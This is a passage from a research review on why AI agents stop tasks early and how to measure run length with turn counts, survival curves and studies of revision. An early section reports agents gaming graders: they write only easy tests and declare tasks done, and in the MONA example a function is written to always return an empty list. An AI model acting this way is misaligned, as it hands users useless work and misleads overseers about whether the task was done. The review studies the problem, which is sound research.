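None of this establishes that a poor sense of time causes early stops. On AutoLab, only 10.1% of runs checked the clock, and only 3.4% of the agents that stopped mentioned time in their final message, so many may never have considered how much time was left. But the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues checked often and still left money unspent, and the single agent in the AgentGA study needed only to count its experiments to track its budget. Showing agents their remaining budget is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent early stops.

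A third explanation is that agents guess how their work will be graded and stop once they expect to pass. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu reports seeing this while training and evaluating coding agents. The agent reasoned about which tests the grader would probably run, wrote a few easy ones, and declared the task done when they passed. Fu also gives an example from Google DeepMind's work on the MONA training method, in which the agent tests a function only on an empty list and then writes it to always return an empty list. The function passes the test but is useless for anything else.

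Fu distinguishes this from cheating because the agent does not tamper with the grader or exploit a loophole. Fu also says the problem tends to get worse in larger models. The account is a practitioner's observation and gives no data on how often the problem occurs or how it varies with model size.

The AutoLab and FrontierSWE results give only mixed support to the idea that agents stop once their work seems good enough to pass. If they did, agents with higher scores should stop more often, but in the main analysis the current score made no difference. On FrontierSWE, however, agents were 7.2 percentage points more likely to stop in the next step after a submission that took the run past the median final score of other models. The corresponding effect on AutoLab was small and could have been due to chance. A direct test would give agents identical tasks but tell some that the grader runs a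 few basic checks and others that it tests every requirement. If the second group worked longer and met more requirements, beliefs about the grader would be at least part of the reason agents stop early.

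## How to build and read a turn-count distribution

Most of the studies so far describe run length with an average, a median or a share of the budget. A turn-count distribution, which gives the number of runs that ended at each turn, keeps more detail. For example, two runs of 10 turns have the same average as a run of 2 turns and a run of 18, but only the second pair contains a run that may have stopped far too soon.

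### Counting turns and recording endings

Researchers first have to decide what counts as a turn, because published definitions differ. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) counts each exchange in which the agent makes one or more tool calls and receives the results. It does not count the final answer. If the agent starts a second agent, all of the second agent's work counts as one tool call. *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts rounds of up to five tool calls each.

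Suppose an agent sends three searches together, opens one of the pages they return, and then answers. It has made four tool calls and given three responses, and Yuan and colleagues would count two turns. Researchers can use any of these counts if they use the same one for every agent they compare.

The record of each run also needs to include why it ended, and the harness's label for this can be wrong. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on 2,620 conversations, each with three requests from a simulated user. The agents could call APIs, send the user a message, or call a finish tool to give a final answer. In 56.1% of its conversations, GPT-OSS-120B wrote an answer as ordinary text instead of calling finish. The harness treated the text as a message, so the simulated user kept replying. In one case, the agent had already answered a question about a basketball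 game's start time, but the request stayed open for three more user messages about topics such as merchandise and food.

The opposite mistake is to count a stop caused by a limit as the agent's own decision. In ToolTurns, when an agent had used up its 15 search messages, the harness prompted it to call finish with whatever it had found. A log of only the last action would show the call to finish but not the prompt.

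A useful record of each run lists the task, model, method, number of turns, score and type of ending. The types should distinguish runs the agent chose to end from runs that hit a limit or ended in an error. Researchers can then plot the runs separately by task, model and method before combining them.

### Survival curves and stopping rates

The number of runs that stop at a late turn depends on how many got that far. If 5 runs out of 100 stop at turn 20, stopping there looks rare. But if only 10 runs were still going, half of them stopped. The stopping rate takes this into account:

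hₜ = dₜ / nₜ

Here nₜ is the number of runs that reached turn t, and dₜ is the number that the agent chose to end there. The survival curve combines these rates to estimate the share of runs that would still be going after turn t if only the agent could end them:

Sₜ = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

This is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, so nobody knows how long they will live. Similarly, a run that hits the turn limit lasted at least that long, but we don't know when the agent would have stopped. Statisticians call such a run censored. It counts in nₜ for every turn it reached, but never in dₜ.

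The table shows 20 invented runs with a limit of six turns.

| Turn | Runs that reached it | Agent stopped | Error | Limit | Stopping rate | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 25% | 30% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 22.5% |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0% | 22.5% |

Eight runs reached turn 4. The agent ended two of them, so the stopping rate was 2/8, or 25%, and survival fell from 40% to 30% (40% × 0.75). Two more runs ended because of malformed output. That left four runs for turn 5, where the agent ended one.

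After turn 5, only 3 of the 20 runs (15%) were still going, but the survival estimate is 22.5%. The estimate is higher because errors cut off two runs that the agent had not chosen to end. A plain histogram shows a fourfold fall in stops, from eight at turn 3 to two at turn 4, but the stopping rate only halved.

These runs average 3.55 turns, which underestimates how long the agent would have worked because it treats the three runs at the limit as if they would have stopped at turn 6. Leaving those three out lowers the average further, to 3.12. The median is safer because it is 3 turns however long the cut-off runs would have lasted.

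Yan and colleagues' agent used all 20 of its rounds in fewer than 5% of cases on every set of questions, so the choice of average matters little in their study. In AgentEHR, ReasoningBank reached the turn limit in nearly 500 cases, and an average would mainly reflect where the researchers had set that limit.

The estimate assumes that the cut-off runs would have continued like the other runs still going at that point. This could be wrong for runs that ended in errors. If an agent tends to produce malformed output when it is confused and about to stop, treating those runs as censored makes it look more persistent than it is. Researchers can check this by calculating the error rate the same way (2/8 at turn 4) and seeing whether errors and stops rise together.

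A limit written into the prompt, like ReflecTool's 15 actions, can also make the stopping rate jump, even though the harness would record self-stops.

Stop rates at late turns are often based on very few runs. At turn 5 in the table, one more stop would have doubled the rate from 25% to 50%. A chart should show how many runs each rate is based on.

Survival curves describe only how long agents keep working. Zheng and colleagues needed a separate measure of how much the surviving runs improved.

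### A narrow early peak

If most runs end within a few turns of each other, the agent may tend to stop there, the tasks may all need about the same amount of work, or the harness may be ending the runs. In GraphEvoResearcher's main experiment, for example, the harness stopped every run at step 2.

Yan and colleagues ran one trained agent on four sets of questions, which allows a good comparison. The agent answers questions about long conversations, books and other texts. In each round, it can search the texts, open folders or read files, and it stops when it judges that it has enough evidence.

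| Questions | Stopped within 5 rounds | Median rounds | 90% of runs ended by | Hit the 20-round limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 95.58% | 3 | round 4 | 0% |
| LongMemEval | 82.80% | 3 | round 6 | 0.40% |
| NarrativeQA | 84.00% | 3 | round 8 | 0% |
| HotpotQA | 43.83% | 6 | round 14 | 4.70% |

This agent stopped after three or four rounds on LoCoMo, but it typically took twice as many on HotpotQA, whose questions require it to connect facts scattered through very long texts. The LoCoMo results alone therefore don't show how long it runs on other tasks.

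This doesn't prove that the agent stopped at the right time on LoCoMo. A language model judged 79.16% of its answers there correct and about a fifth wrong, and Yan and colleagues do not report accuracy by number of rounds. They also point out that the agent may decide it has enough evidence before it has found everything.

The way the texts were organized also affected the number of rounds. With the LoCoMo conversations sorted into folders with short summaries, the agent averaged 3.16 rounds and an F1 score of 52.09, compared with 3.57 rounds and 49.06 when the same conversations were in one unsorted store. F1 here measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference. The shorter runs gave better answers, probably because the agent spent less time looking for the right file.

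### A long tail or a pile-up at the limit

If many runs end at the turn limit, the limit may be too low for the tasks, the agent may be stuck, or it may have no acceptable way to report an obstacle. You can't tell which from a chart, because every run that would have gone further stops at the same turn count.

Yuan and colleagues let some runs go on for hundreds of turns, so their results include long runs that a low limit would have cut short. They ran two open models in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with the models' step-by-step "thinking" switched on or off. On ADE-Bench, a set of data-analysis tasks, Gemma 4 31B averaged 18.0 turns with thinking on and 108.8 with it off. The longest run with thinking off took 786 turns.

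With thinking off, Gemma tried to edit files 2,757 times on these tasks, and 95.4% of the attempts failed. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the agent was caught in a cycle of failed edits and retries, so the long runs were not more thorough. Under AgentEHR's limit of 100 turns, the longest of these runs would have appeared in a single bar at 100.

A large spread can be a sign of this kind of problem. For Gemma with thinking off, the standard deviation was 178.7 turns, well above the average, which means a few very long runs pulled the average up. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, averaged 62.4 turns with thinking off on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, but most of its runs there were long. A high average can therefore come from a few runaway runs or from tasks that regularly take many turns, and researchers need the whole distribution to tell which.

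Turn counts also don't measure how much text an agent has to handle. SWE-bench Pro produced the largest histories in the study, averaging 69,000 to 80,000 tokens, but the most extreme turn counts occurred elsewhere. A run with few turns may still include several long files.

### Two peaks, or a peak that moves

Two separate peaks usually suggest that the chart mixes two kinds of run. The peaks could come from easy and hard tasks, two models, or runs that crashed early and runs that finished normally. They could also come from a single agent that sometimes guesses and sometimes investigates. Plotting each task separately rules out differences in difficulty between tasks. If two peaks remain when the same model repeats the same task, researchers can compare a short run with a long one to see where they diverged.

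Mixing tasks is a particular danger with self-evolving agents because some change their own training tasks. *CoEvolve* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained models on tasks that a language model had invented. During training, the system looked for weak points, such as tasks the agent used to solve but now failed, or tasks it solved only sometimes. The language model then explored the software around those weak points and wrote new tasks, which the system added to the training set every ten steps.

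Yang and colleagues compared the new tasks with original tasks from BFCL, a test of how well models call software functions, and found that the turn-count distribution had shifted towards longer runs. One original task took three calls to copy a file to another folder and rename it, while an invented one took five to create a file, put text in it, copy it, and confirm that both versions matched.

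Runs could therefore get longer during this training even if the agent's stopping habits never changed, or shorter if a system invented easier tasks. To see whether an agent has learned to stop earlier or later, researchers should test it on a fixed set of tasks before and after each evolution cycle.

### A spike at zero tool calls

Some agents answer without using any tools. In ToolTurns, GPT-5.4-mini made no API call on 28.3% of first requests, compared with 1.1% to 9.2% for the other eight models. It succeeded on 44.3% of the first requests it handled without an API call and 57.6% of all first requests, which implies a success rate of about 63% when it did call an API.

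GPT-5.4-mini probably stopped too early on some requests, but the two groups contain different requests. The ones where it skipped the tools may have been harder, or the available tools less useful, and Gholami and colleagues do not report how other models did on them. Even if GPT-5.4-mini had scored 63% across all first requests, it would have remained well behind Claude Opus 4.8, at 74.7%, so avoiding tools is unlikely to be its only weakness.

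An agent can also be right to answer without tools. The model may already know the answer, or a self-evolving agent may have it in a stored lesson. In one ToolTurns conversation about a Samsung phone, the product database returned unusable results, so Claude Opus 4.8 told the user this and described the phone from its own knowledge. The language model that judged the answers accepted the response. A spike at zero can also be a recording error, if the agent writes its tool calls as ordinary text and the harness never runs them.

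Across the nine models, how runs ended correlated with success much more strongly than how many API calls they contained. When an agent called finish, it could mark the request as one it was giving up on. Models that did this more often had lower success rates, with a rank correlation of −0.93, where −1 would mean a perfectly reversed order. The average number of API calls per conversation had almost no relationship with success, with a rank correlation of −0.03. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 3.6 calls per conversation and succeeded on 56.3% of requests, while GPT-4o-mini averaged 15.6 calls and succeeded on 57.0%.

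Giving up is linked to failure partly because an abandoned request will nearly always count as a failure. The link is still useful to know, since a chart of turn counts would put an agent that gave up after three calls in the same bar as one that found the answer in three.

One conversation shows how an agent can waste extra calls. A user asked when a big game was taking place, without naming the sport or the team. GPT-4o-mini guessed basketball and reported a playoff game instead of asking which game the user meant. When the user explained that they wanted the Los Angeles Lakers' first home game in October, the agent made eleven more calls, mostly for games from the wrong season, and said it could not find the date.

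### A fixed habit or a set of similar tasks

Two different agents can have identical turn-count distributions. Suppose agent A stops at turn 8 on every task, whatever the task needs. Agent B stops when it has enough evidence, but researchers have given it only easy tasks that need eight turns each. After 60 runs of each agent, both charts show a single bar of height 60 at turn 8.

Splitting the runs by the number of turns each task needs reveals the difference.

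| Turns the task needs | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 runs, all ending at turn 8 | No runs |
| 8 | 20 runs, all ending at turn 8 | 60 runs, all ending at turn 8 |
| 16 | 20 runs, all ending at turn 8 | No runs |

Agent A wasted four turns on each of the shortest tasks and stopped eight turns short on each of the longest. Agent B used as many turns as its tasks required. But B never had a 16-turn task, so the table doesn't show whether it would keep going on one. B would have produced the same results even if it had A's habit. Only a test with tasks of different lengths could show whether it does.

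Researchers have to estimate how many turns a task needs without relying on the agent under study. If they used agent A's own runs, they would conclude that every task needs eight turns. They could instead use a reference solution, such as the three calls in the file-copying task, or the shortest successful runs by several other agents. These estimates are rough, since a task may have more than one good solution, but they only need to separate short tasks from long ones.

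Researchers could make this table for a self-evolving agent before and after it learns. If its runs on the 16-turn tasks drop to 12 turns and its scores hold steady, it has probably found a shortcut. If its runs on every type of task shrink to eight turns and its scores on the longest ones fall, it has probably developed a habit of stopping at eight turns.

### When combining tasks reverses the result

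Mixing easy and hard tasks can also distort a comparison of run length with success. The table shows an invented agent with 100 runs in each row.

| Tasks | Turns | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 90% |
| Easy | 15 | 95% |
| Hard | 20 | 20% |
| Hard | 40 | 50% |

Within each type of task, longer runs succeeded more often than shorter ones, by 5 percentage points on easy tasks and 30 on hard ones. When all tasks are combined, the result reverses, with runs of up to 15 turns succeeding 92.5% of the time and runs of 20 turns or more succeeding 35% of the time. The combined figures are a misleading reason to keep the agent's runs short, because nearly all the difference between short and long runs comes from the difficulty of the tasks. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

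The split also shows that extra turns helped more on hard tasks. On easy tasks, seven more turns added 5 points, or about 0.7 points per turn. On hard tasks, 20 more turns added 30 points, or 1.5 per turn. A single rule such as "stop after 15 turns" would save few turns on easy tasks and end hard ones before the agent had a reasonable chance to solve them.

Real results often have the same ambiguity. On GAIA, a set of general research tasks, Yuan and colleagues found that Qwen's failed runs with thinking on had histories averaging 64,700 tokens, against 45,600 for successful runs. The long histories may have confused the model, or hard tasks may have caused both the long histories and the failures. Figures that combine all GAIA tasks can't separate these explanations. Gemma showed the opposite pattern on SWE-bench Pro with thinking off, where successful runs had longer histories than failed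 ones (82,200 tokens against 72,300).

Even "easy" and "hard" may be too broad, since tasks within the hard group will still vary in difficulty. Comparing runs of the same task avoids this problem.

### Measuring what happened during the turns

*TIDE* (2026), a framework for analysing records of agents' runs, raises the more basic objection that turn counts ignore what an agent does in each turn. An agent that tries six different repairs and one that repeats a failed repair six times both take six turns. *TIDE* offers three other measures.

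One of them, the area under variation (AUV), covers how soon an agent solves its tasks. If Pₜ is the share of tasks solved within t turns and T is the last turn considered, then

AUV = (1/T) × Σ (Pₜ + Pₜ₊₁)/2

where the sum runs from t = 0 to T − 1. Suppose two agents each solve 80% of their tasks within four turns. One has solved 50% after the first turn and 80% after the second, so its AUV is (0.25 + 0.65 + 0.80 + 0.80)/4 = 0.625. The other has solved 0%, 20%, 50% and 80% after turns 1 to 4, and its AUV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.35 + 0.65)/4 = 0.275. In TIDE's experiments, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both solved 80.7% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, but Gemini had the higher AUV (0.629 against 0.590) because it solved them sooner.

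An agent can get a low turn count by giving up quickly, but it can't get a high AUV that way because only solved tasks add to AUV. We can't tell from a low AUV, however, whether the agent gave up on the unsolved tasks too soon or could never have solved them.

The loop ratio is the share of an agent's actions that belong to loops. TIDE calls a series of actions a cycle if it returns the environment to an earlier state. If the agent immediately repeats the same cycle, the repeat counts as a loop. For example, an agent might open a drawer, close it, open it again, close it again and then walk to the fridge. The second opening and closing form a loop, so two of the five actions count and the loop ratio is 40%.

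Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, had a loop ratio of 32.0% in FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's loop ratio was at most 0.2% in all five environments. For the four models that TIDE examined in detail on FrozenLake, tasks with more looping had lower AUV, though some tasks with little looping also went badly.

TIDE links loops to overconfidence because the models' probabilities were more concentrated on one action during loops than at other times. If overconfidence causes loops, it can make runs longer as well as shorter. But language models tend to predict repeated text easily, so the high confidence could be a result of the loop rather than its cause.

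The loop ratio requires exact repetition in text environments, so an agent that slightly rewords a failed edit each time might not register as looping. AgentEHR's error categories are broader because they include near-identical calls. The loop ratio also can't detect missing work, since an agent that makes one search and stops has a ratio of zero.

The third measure, the memory index, is the AUV with the history of the current run available minus the AUV without it. This history doesn't include lessons from earlier runs. It grows with each turn and can help or hurt the agent, depending on the task. In ALFWorld, where an agent has to remember which cupboards, drawers and other places it has searched, nearly all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUV depended on the history (0.622 of 0.629). In FrozenLake, where the whole grid is visible at every turn, the history reduced Phi-4-reasoning's AUV by 0.219.

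All three measures are easiest to apply when a program can recognize the state of the environment and check whether the task is solved. If the task were diagnosing a patient from hospital records, researchers would need a different test of useful work, such as whether the agent found new evidence in each turn.

### What a claim of shallow reasoning needs

AgentEHR's heatmap, which shows how many cases ended in each range of turns, is good evidence that many of ReflecTool's runs were short. To support the further claim that an agent's reasoning was shallow, researchers should report the following alongside its turn counts:

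- **Definition of a turn.** This should cover parallel tool calls, closing answers and work by other agents.
- **Limits and instructions.** Readers need the turn limit and anything in the prompt that tells the agent how long to work.
- **Reasons for ending.** Self-stops, limits, errors and forced answers should have separate counts, with survival curves if many runs were cut off.
- **Separate results.** The counts should be available for each task, model and method, with the number of runs behind them.
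- **Turns needed.** An estimate for each task should come from a source other than the agent under study.
- **Scores by run length.** These should compare short and long runs of the same task.
- **Content of the turns.** Researchers should check how many turns brought in new evidence and whether the agent skipped a required step, as in the 101-turn AgentEHR run with no name lookup.
- **Effect of continuing.** Reopening some of the short runs would show whether more work changes the answers, and whether it improves them.

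## Whether more turns mean deeper reasoning

The amount of reasoning in a turn varies widely. A model can work through twenty steps of inference before a single tool call, or spend twenty turns on small variations of one search. Some of its reasoning may also never appear in the transcript.

Turn counts would still be a useful guide if longer runs usually gave better answers. Researchers have tested this by varying when models answer and how often they search or revise their work. More turns tend to help when they bring in evidence the model lacked, but otherwise the results range from large gains to large losses.

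### Turns that do not build on each other

A step adds depth only if it needs an earlier result, so one way to test a long run is to check whether the agent uses what it learns along the way. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) came close to this test. Its benchmark, ORACLE, hides a rule, such as an encryption method or an electronic circuit, inside a "black box". A model sends inputs to the box, sees the outputs, and then must predict the outputs for new inputs.

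Normally the model sees each output before it chooses the next input. In another version of the test, it had to choose all its inputs before seeing any outputs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini did about equally well in both versions on circuits and encryption, so ten turns helped them about as much as one batch of ten inputs on these tasks.

One of o4-mini's runs shows how this can happen. The box was a circuit with eight on/off inputs, and its hidden rule involved XOR, which gives "on" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Eight of the model's ten queries switched on a single input. Such queries cannot distinguish XOR from OR, which also gives "on" when both inputs are on. The model tested only one pair of inputs switched on together, and it predicted none of the new outputs correctly.

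But extra turns can be useful without making the reasoning deeper. When Yin and colleagues raised the limit from 10 turns to 20, average accuracy across 19 models rose by more than 10% on circuits, code and puzzles. Twenty separate observations can reveal more than ten, even if none builds on the others. Accuracy hardly changed on physics, encryption and games. The researchers attributed the physics result mainly to poor calculation, which more observations would not fix.

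The experiments also doubled the number of attempts at each test question, so exploration may not explain all of the gains. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may explore better.

### Why early answers go with lower scores

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) simulated conversations in which a user reveals a task piece by piece. In one, the user asks how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Over the next few turns, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. The model may ask questions, discuss the problem or attempt an answer at any point.

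Conversations tended to score higher when the model made its first attempt later. Across 15 models, scores averaged 30.9 out of 100 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. These figures cover only mathematics and coding, because on the other four tasks the models usually attempted an answer on the first turn.

This is a correlation, because the models chose when to answer. They may have answered early on harder or more confusing problems. Ending each conversation at the first correct answer could also exaggerate the difference.

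If the researchers measured timing against the actual length of each conversation, every correct first answer would fall in the latest group, no matter how early it came, because a correct answer ends the conversation. Suppose the user has five pieces of information to reveal and the model first answers on turn 3. If the answer is correct, the conversation stops there, so the attempt comes at the end. A wrong answer would instead come 60% of the way through, because the conversation continues to turn 5.

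Another of their experiments gives better evidence that a conversation can hurt a model's later answers. After giving the last piece of information, the user restated everything in one message and the model tried again. GPT-4o scored 76.6 this way, compared with 90.9 when it received the same pieces together at the start. It had all the information in both cases, so something in the earlier conversation seems to have lowered its score.

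Laban and Hayashi think models rely too heavily on their own early attempts, including guesses about details the user hasn't given yet. Correct programs averaged 850 characters when the models received the task in pieces and 668 when they received it all at once, which suggests that the models kept adding to old attempts instead of starting again. But the conversations also contained questions and discussion, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm the early answers did by themselves.

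The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reason for longer within each turn but lost about as much accuracy as the others. Their replies were also 33% longer on average, and the researchers suspect that longer replies introduce more assumptions.

### Holding back a diagnosis

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, varied when models could answer. They split 1,035 medical cases into short pieces, such as the patient's age, symptoms and laboratory results, and showed them to 11 models one turn at a time. In one condition, the model saw the multiple-choice question first, with instructions to wait until it had enough information. It could answer at any turn and change its answer later. In the other condition, the model saw the question only after all the evidence.

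Some models chose an answer before seeing any information about the patient. Med42-70B, a model trained for medicine, did this in 99.9% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it in 3.7%.

Models were on average 20.1 percentage points more accurate when the question came last than in their first answers when it came first. This gap reflects both seeing more evidence and not committing to an answer early. The final answers in the question-first condition help separate the two effects, because by then the models had seen all the evidence. The table shows accuracy on the 600 cases from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, for the six models that almost always gave a final answer.

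| Model | First answer, question first | Final answer, question first | Question last | Whole case in one message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| o4-mini | 76.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 95.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| Med42-70B | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Med42-8B | 38.7% | 48.9% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 31.1% | 29.4% | 39.0% | 46.5% |

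Waiting in itself helped some models considerably and others hardly at all. GPT-5-mini gained 18.5 points when the question came last, 18.3 from seeing the rest of the evidence and only 0.2 from not having answered early. It readily corrected itself, changing a wrong answer to a right one in 20.0% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 1.7%. Med42-70B gained 29.8 points from the rest of the evidence and another 10.7 from not having answered early.

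The second effect also occurs in Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it is not limited to weak models. On 249 cases with laboratory results, the model's final accuracy was 71% to 81% with the question first, depending on when the results appeared, and 90% to 94% with the question last. Part of the gap may come from the 7% to 13% of question-first runs in which it never gave an answer.

An agent can't correct itself after it calls finish. If GPT-5-mini's first answers had been final, its accuracy would have stayed at 76.5%. Feng and colleagues found a similar loss in early diagnoses compared with those delayed until the evidence was sufficient.

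The last column shows that taking more turns did not in itself improve results. GPT-5-mini did as well when it read the whole case in one message as when it read it over about ten turns, and the weaker models did better with one message. When a model doesn't have to gather the evidence itself, splitting the work into more turns mostly adds cost.

Fang and colleagues also varied the turn on which laboratory results appeared in ten-turn cases. When the results appeared on turn 2, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer immediately in 75.0% of cases, compared with 13.9% when they appeared on turn 5. The researchers recommend saving such striking evidence for later turns. But across the 249 cases, GPT-5-mini's first answers were right about 77% of the time wherever the results appeared.

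### Searching for missing evidence

In those medical cases, the next piece of evidence arrived whatever the model did, but an agent that has to search can miss something important unless it notices the gap and looks for it. *SEMA-RAG* (Huang, Chen and Cheng, 2026) describes a system for medical questions that explicitly checks for gaps and searches to fill them. After each round of searching textbooks and medical articles, a language model decides whether the evidence is sufficient. If not, it describes what is missing and writes up to three new queries. The search ends when the model judges the evidence sufficient, has no more queries or reaches the limit on rounds.

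One question concerns a patient who develops pneumonia on his seventh day in hospital after a stroke. The model's first search returns general information about pneumonia after strokes. The model identifies that these results don't account for the length of his stay, and searches for how infections caught in hospital differ from those caught elsewhere. The new results point to *Staphylococcus aureus*, the correct answer. A system that searched only once answered with the bacterium that most often causes pneumonia outside hospital.

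With DeepSeek-V3.1 on MedQA, the full system answered 89.95% of questions correctly, compared with 83.58% when limited to one round of searching. Accuracy peaked with a limit of two or three rounds. Searching beyond that did not help and sometimes added irrelevant material.

The system usually used its second round of searching. A question takes four model calls with one round and five with two, and the average was 4.8, which implies that about 80% of questions went to a second round. Within those two rounds, allowing three new queries instead of one raised accuracy from 86.72% to 89.95%, an improvement that a count of rounds would not reflect.

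More searching also did not guarantee better answers. An older system, i-MedRAG, made nine searches over three fixed rounds and scored 74.78%, below the 77.53% that the same model scored without searching. SEMA-RAG averaged 3.4 searches. Huang and colleagues attribute its performance to its ability to target gaps and stop when it has enough evidence, but its separate steps for interpreting the question and weighing the evidence also helped.

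The peak at two or three rounds may not apply to hospital records. An exam question already contains the patient's details, so the system needs to look up only general medical knowledge. An agent in AgentEHR must also find the patient's details among thousands of entries. SEMA-RAG is "self-evolving" only in a narrow sense, since it adapts its searches to the current question but keeps no lessons for the next one.

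### Checking an answer again

A model can also use extra turns to reread its own work. In *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a loop in which a model answers, criticizes its answer, and then confirms or revises it. On 100 questions from Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, accuracy was 74% with a limit of one, two or three responses, and 73% with a limit of four.

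The model rarely used the extra responses it was allowed. With limits of two, three and four, it averaged 2.00, 2.08 and 2.06 responses, because it usually confirmed its answer at the first check. The experiment shows that allowing longer reflection made no difference, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if the model reflected longer.

The first check was not very reliable either. In a larger test of 500 questions, 26% of the first answers were wrong, and the model confirmed well over half of those (16% of all answers). A higher limit would not help with these confirmed errors, because the model had already approved them.

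The same loop did much better on MATH, a set of competition problems, raising accuracy from 26.2% to 40.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 31.6% to 43.2% for Qwen2.5-72B. Yu and colleagues conclude that reflection helps most where a model's first attempts are unreliable. That is plausible, but the starting scores are surprisingly low for these models, so some of the gain may come from rewriting correct answers in a form the scoring program could read.

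Forcing the model to continue did not improve its accuracy. When it had to produce three responses every time, it scored 36.8% on MATH and 71.2% on Big-Bench Hard, compared with 40.4% and 74.0% when it could stop after confirming its answer. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they give no reason to think that stopping early reduced its accuracy.

### Different results for ideas, code and mathematics

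The effect of repeated revision also depends on the kind of task. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) had four models revise their answers over 12 turns on 50 problems each in scientific ideas, coding and advanced mathematics. Some instructions were vague, such as "Improve it", while others were specific, such as requests for faster code or more detail in each step of a proof.

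Coding results were best at the start. Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests on up to 90% of problems on its first turn, but the stronger models' pass rates often fell close to zero by turn 4. The experiment's design made this more likely, because after the first turn each model saw only its previous output and the new instruction. It could no longer check what the program was supposed to do, so a change that looked like an improvement could easily break the program. An agent that can still see the task and can run tests should do better.

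Ideas changed most in the first few turns and settled by turn 5. Later turns often added words without adding much thought. When asked for more novelty, Llama-3.1-8B ended with an idea more than 16 times as long as its first but with very few new phrases. Specific instructions could still help in later turns. When Claude was told to make its ideas more practical, they reached near-perfect scores for clarity and feasibility by turn 8.

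In mathematics, the gains came late, with Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rising from 6.9% on the first turn to 40.5% on the twelfth. Accuracy on the last turn depended heavily on the instruction. It was about 82% when the model was told to explain each step in more detail, 34% when it was told to "improve" the solution, and at most 16% when it was told to "refine" it. Writing out the steps may have exposed mistakes that went unnoticed in the shorter solutions.

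The exact figure is somewhat uncertain, because 82% accuracy is remarkably high for a small model on problems this hard and another language model judged the answers. The gap between instructions is still informative, and the number of turns can't explain it because all the runs had 12.

### Revisions that undo earlier work

A revision can fix some parts of an answer and break others. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in agents that write long research reports. A turn in this study is a full cycle of planning, searching the web and rewriting the whole report. DeepSeek-V4-Flash visited about 630 web pages in a single turn.

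The researchers gave three models 50 tasks and scored the reports against nearly 2,000 criteria in total. When the agents revised their first reports without outside guidance, they searched more, but their average scores changed by only −0.5 to +2.4 points out of 100. DeepSeek's revised reports met 199 criteria that its first reports had missed, but missed 198 that those had met.

The second turn was far more useful when the agents received advice on gaps in their research, with scores rising by 8 to 15 points. The program that wrote the advice had access to the criteria each report had failed, so a real user could rarely give such well-targeted help.

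A third turn, again with guidance, raised DeepSeek's score by 4.0 points and GPT-4.1-mini's by 1.3, but it lowered GPT-4.1's by 5.0. Some simple arithmetic helps to explain the difference. Let p be the share of criteria that a report already meets, a the share of unmet criteria that a revision fixes, and b the share of met criteria that it breaks. The share of criteria met then changes by

(1 − p)a − pb

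which is positive only if p is below a/(a + b). This is the break-even point in the table.

| Model | Criteria met before the third turn (p) | Unmet criteria fixed (a) | Met criteria broken (b) | Break-even point | Net change in criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57% | 27.5% | 18.6% | 60% | +26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 27.2% | 23.6% | 54% | −62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69% | 31.5% | 9.0% | 78% | +74 |

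GPT-4.1's reports had already passed the point where a rewrite fixed as much as it broke, so another rewrite made them worse. DeepSeek's reports started out better but could still improve because its rewrites broke much less. From the second report to the third, DeepSeek kept 54% of its citations, while GPT-4.1 kept 27% and rewrote nearly all of its text.

GPT-4.1's report on the finances of CME Group, a company that runs financial exchanges, shows how this damage happens. The agent was advised to use quarterly filings, and it found some of the missing figures. But it failed to find one that several calculations depended on, and while rewriting the report it dropped a $500 million debt that the first version had listed. The report's score fell from 14.0 to 10.1.

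This risk comes from how the agents save their work. AutoLab keeps a run's best score, so the risk did not arise there, and matched runs gained several points by continuing. An agent that edits a report in place, or keeps the old version until the new one proves better, would risk less by taking another turn.

### Long reasoning with an early stop

A short run can also contain a lot of reasoning. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron and colleagues (2025) examined 4,018 runs in which agents tried to fix bugs in real software. They define overthinking as reasoning at length instead of acting and looking at the result. In one form, which they call premature disengagement, the agent ends the task because it has predicted the outcome, without running anything to check.

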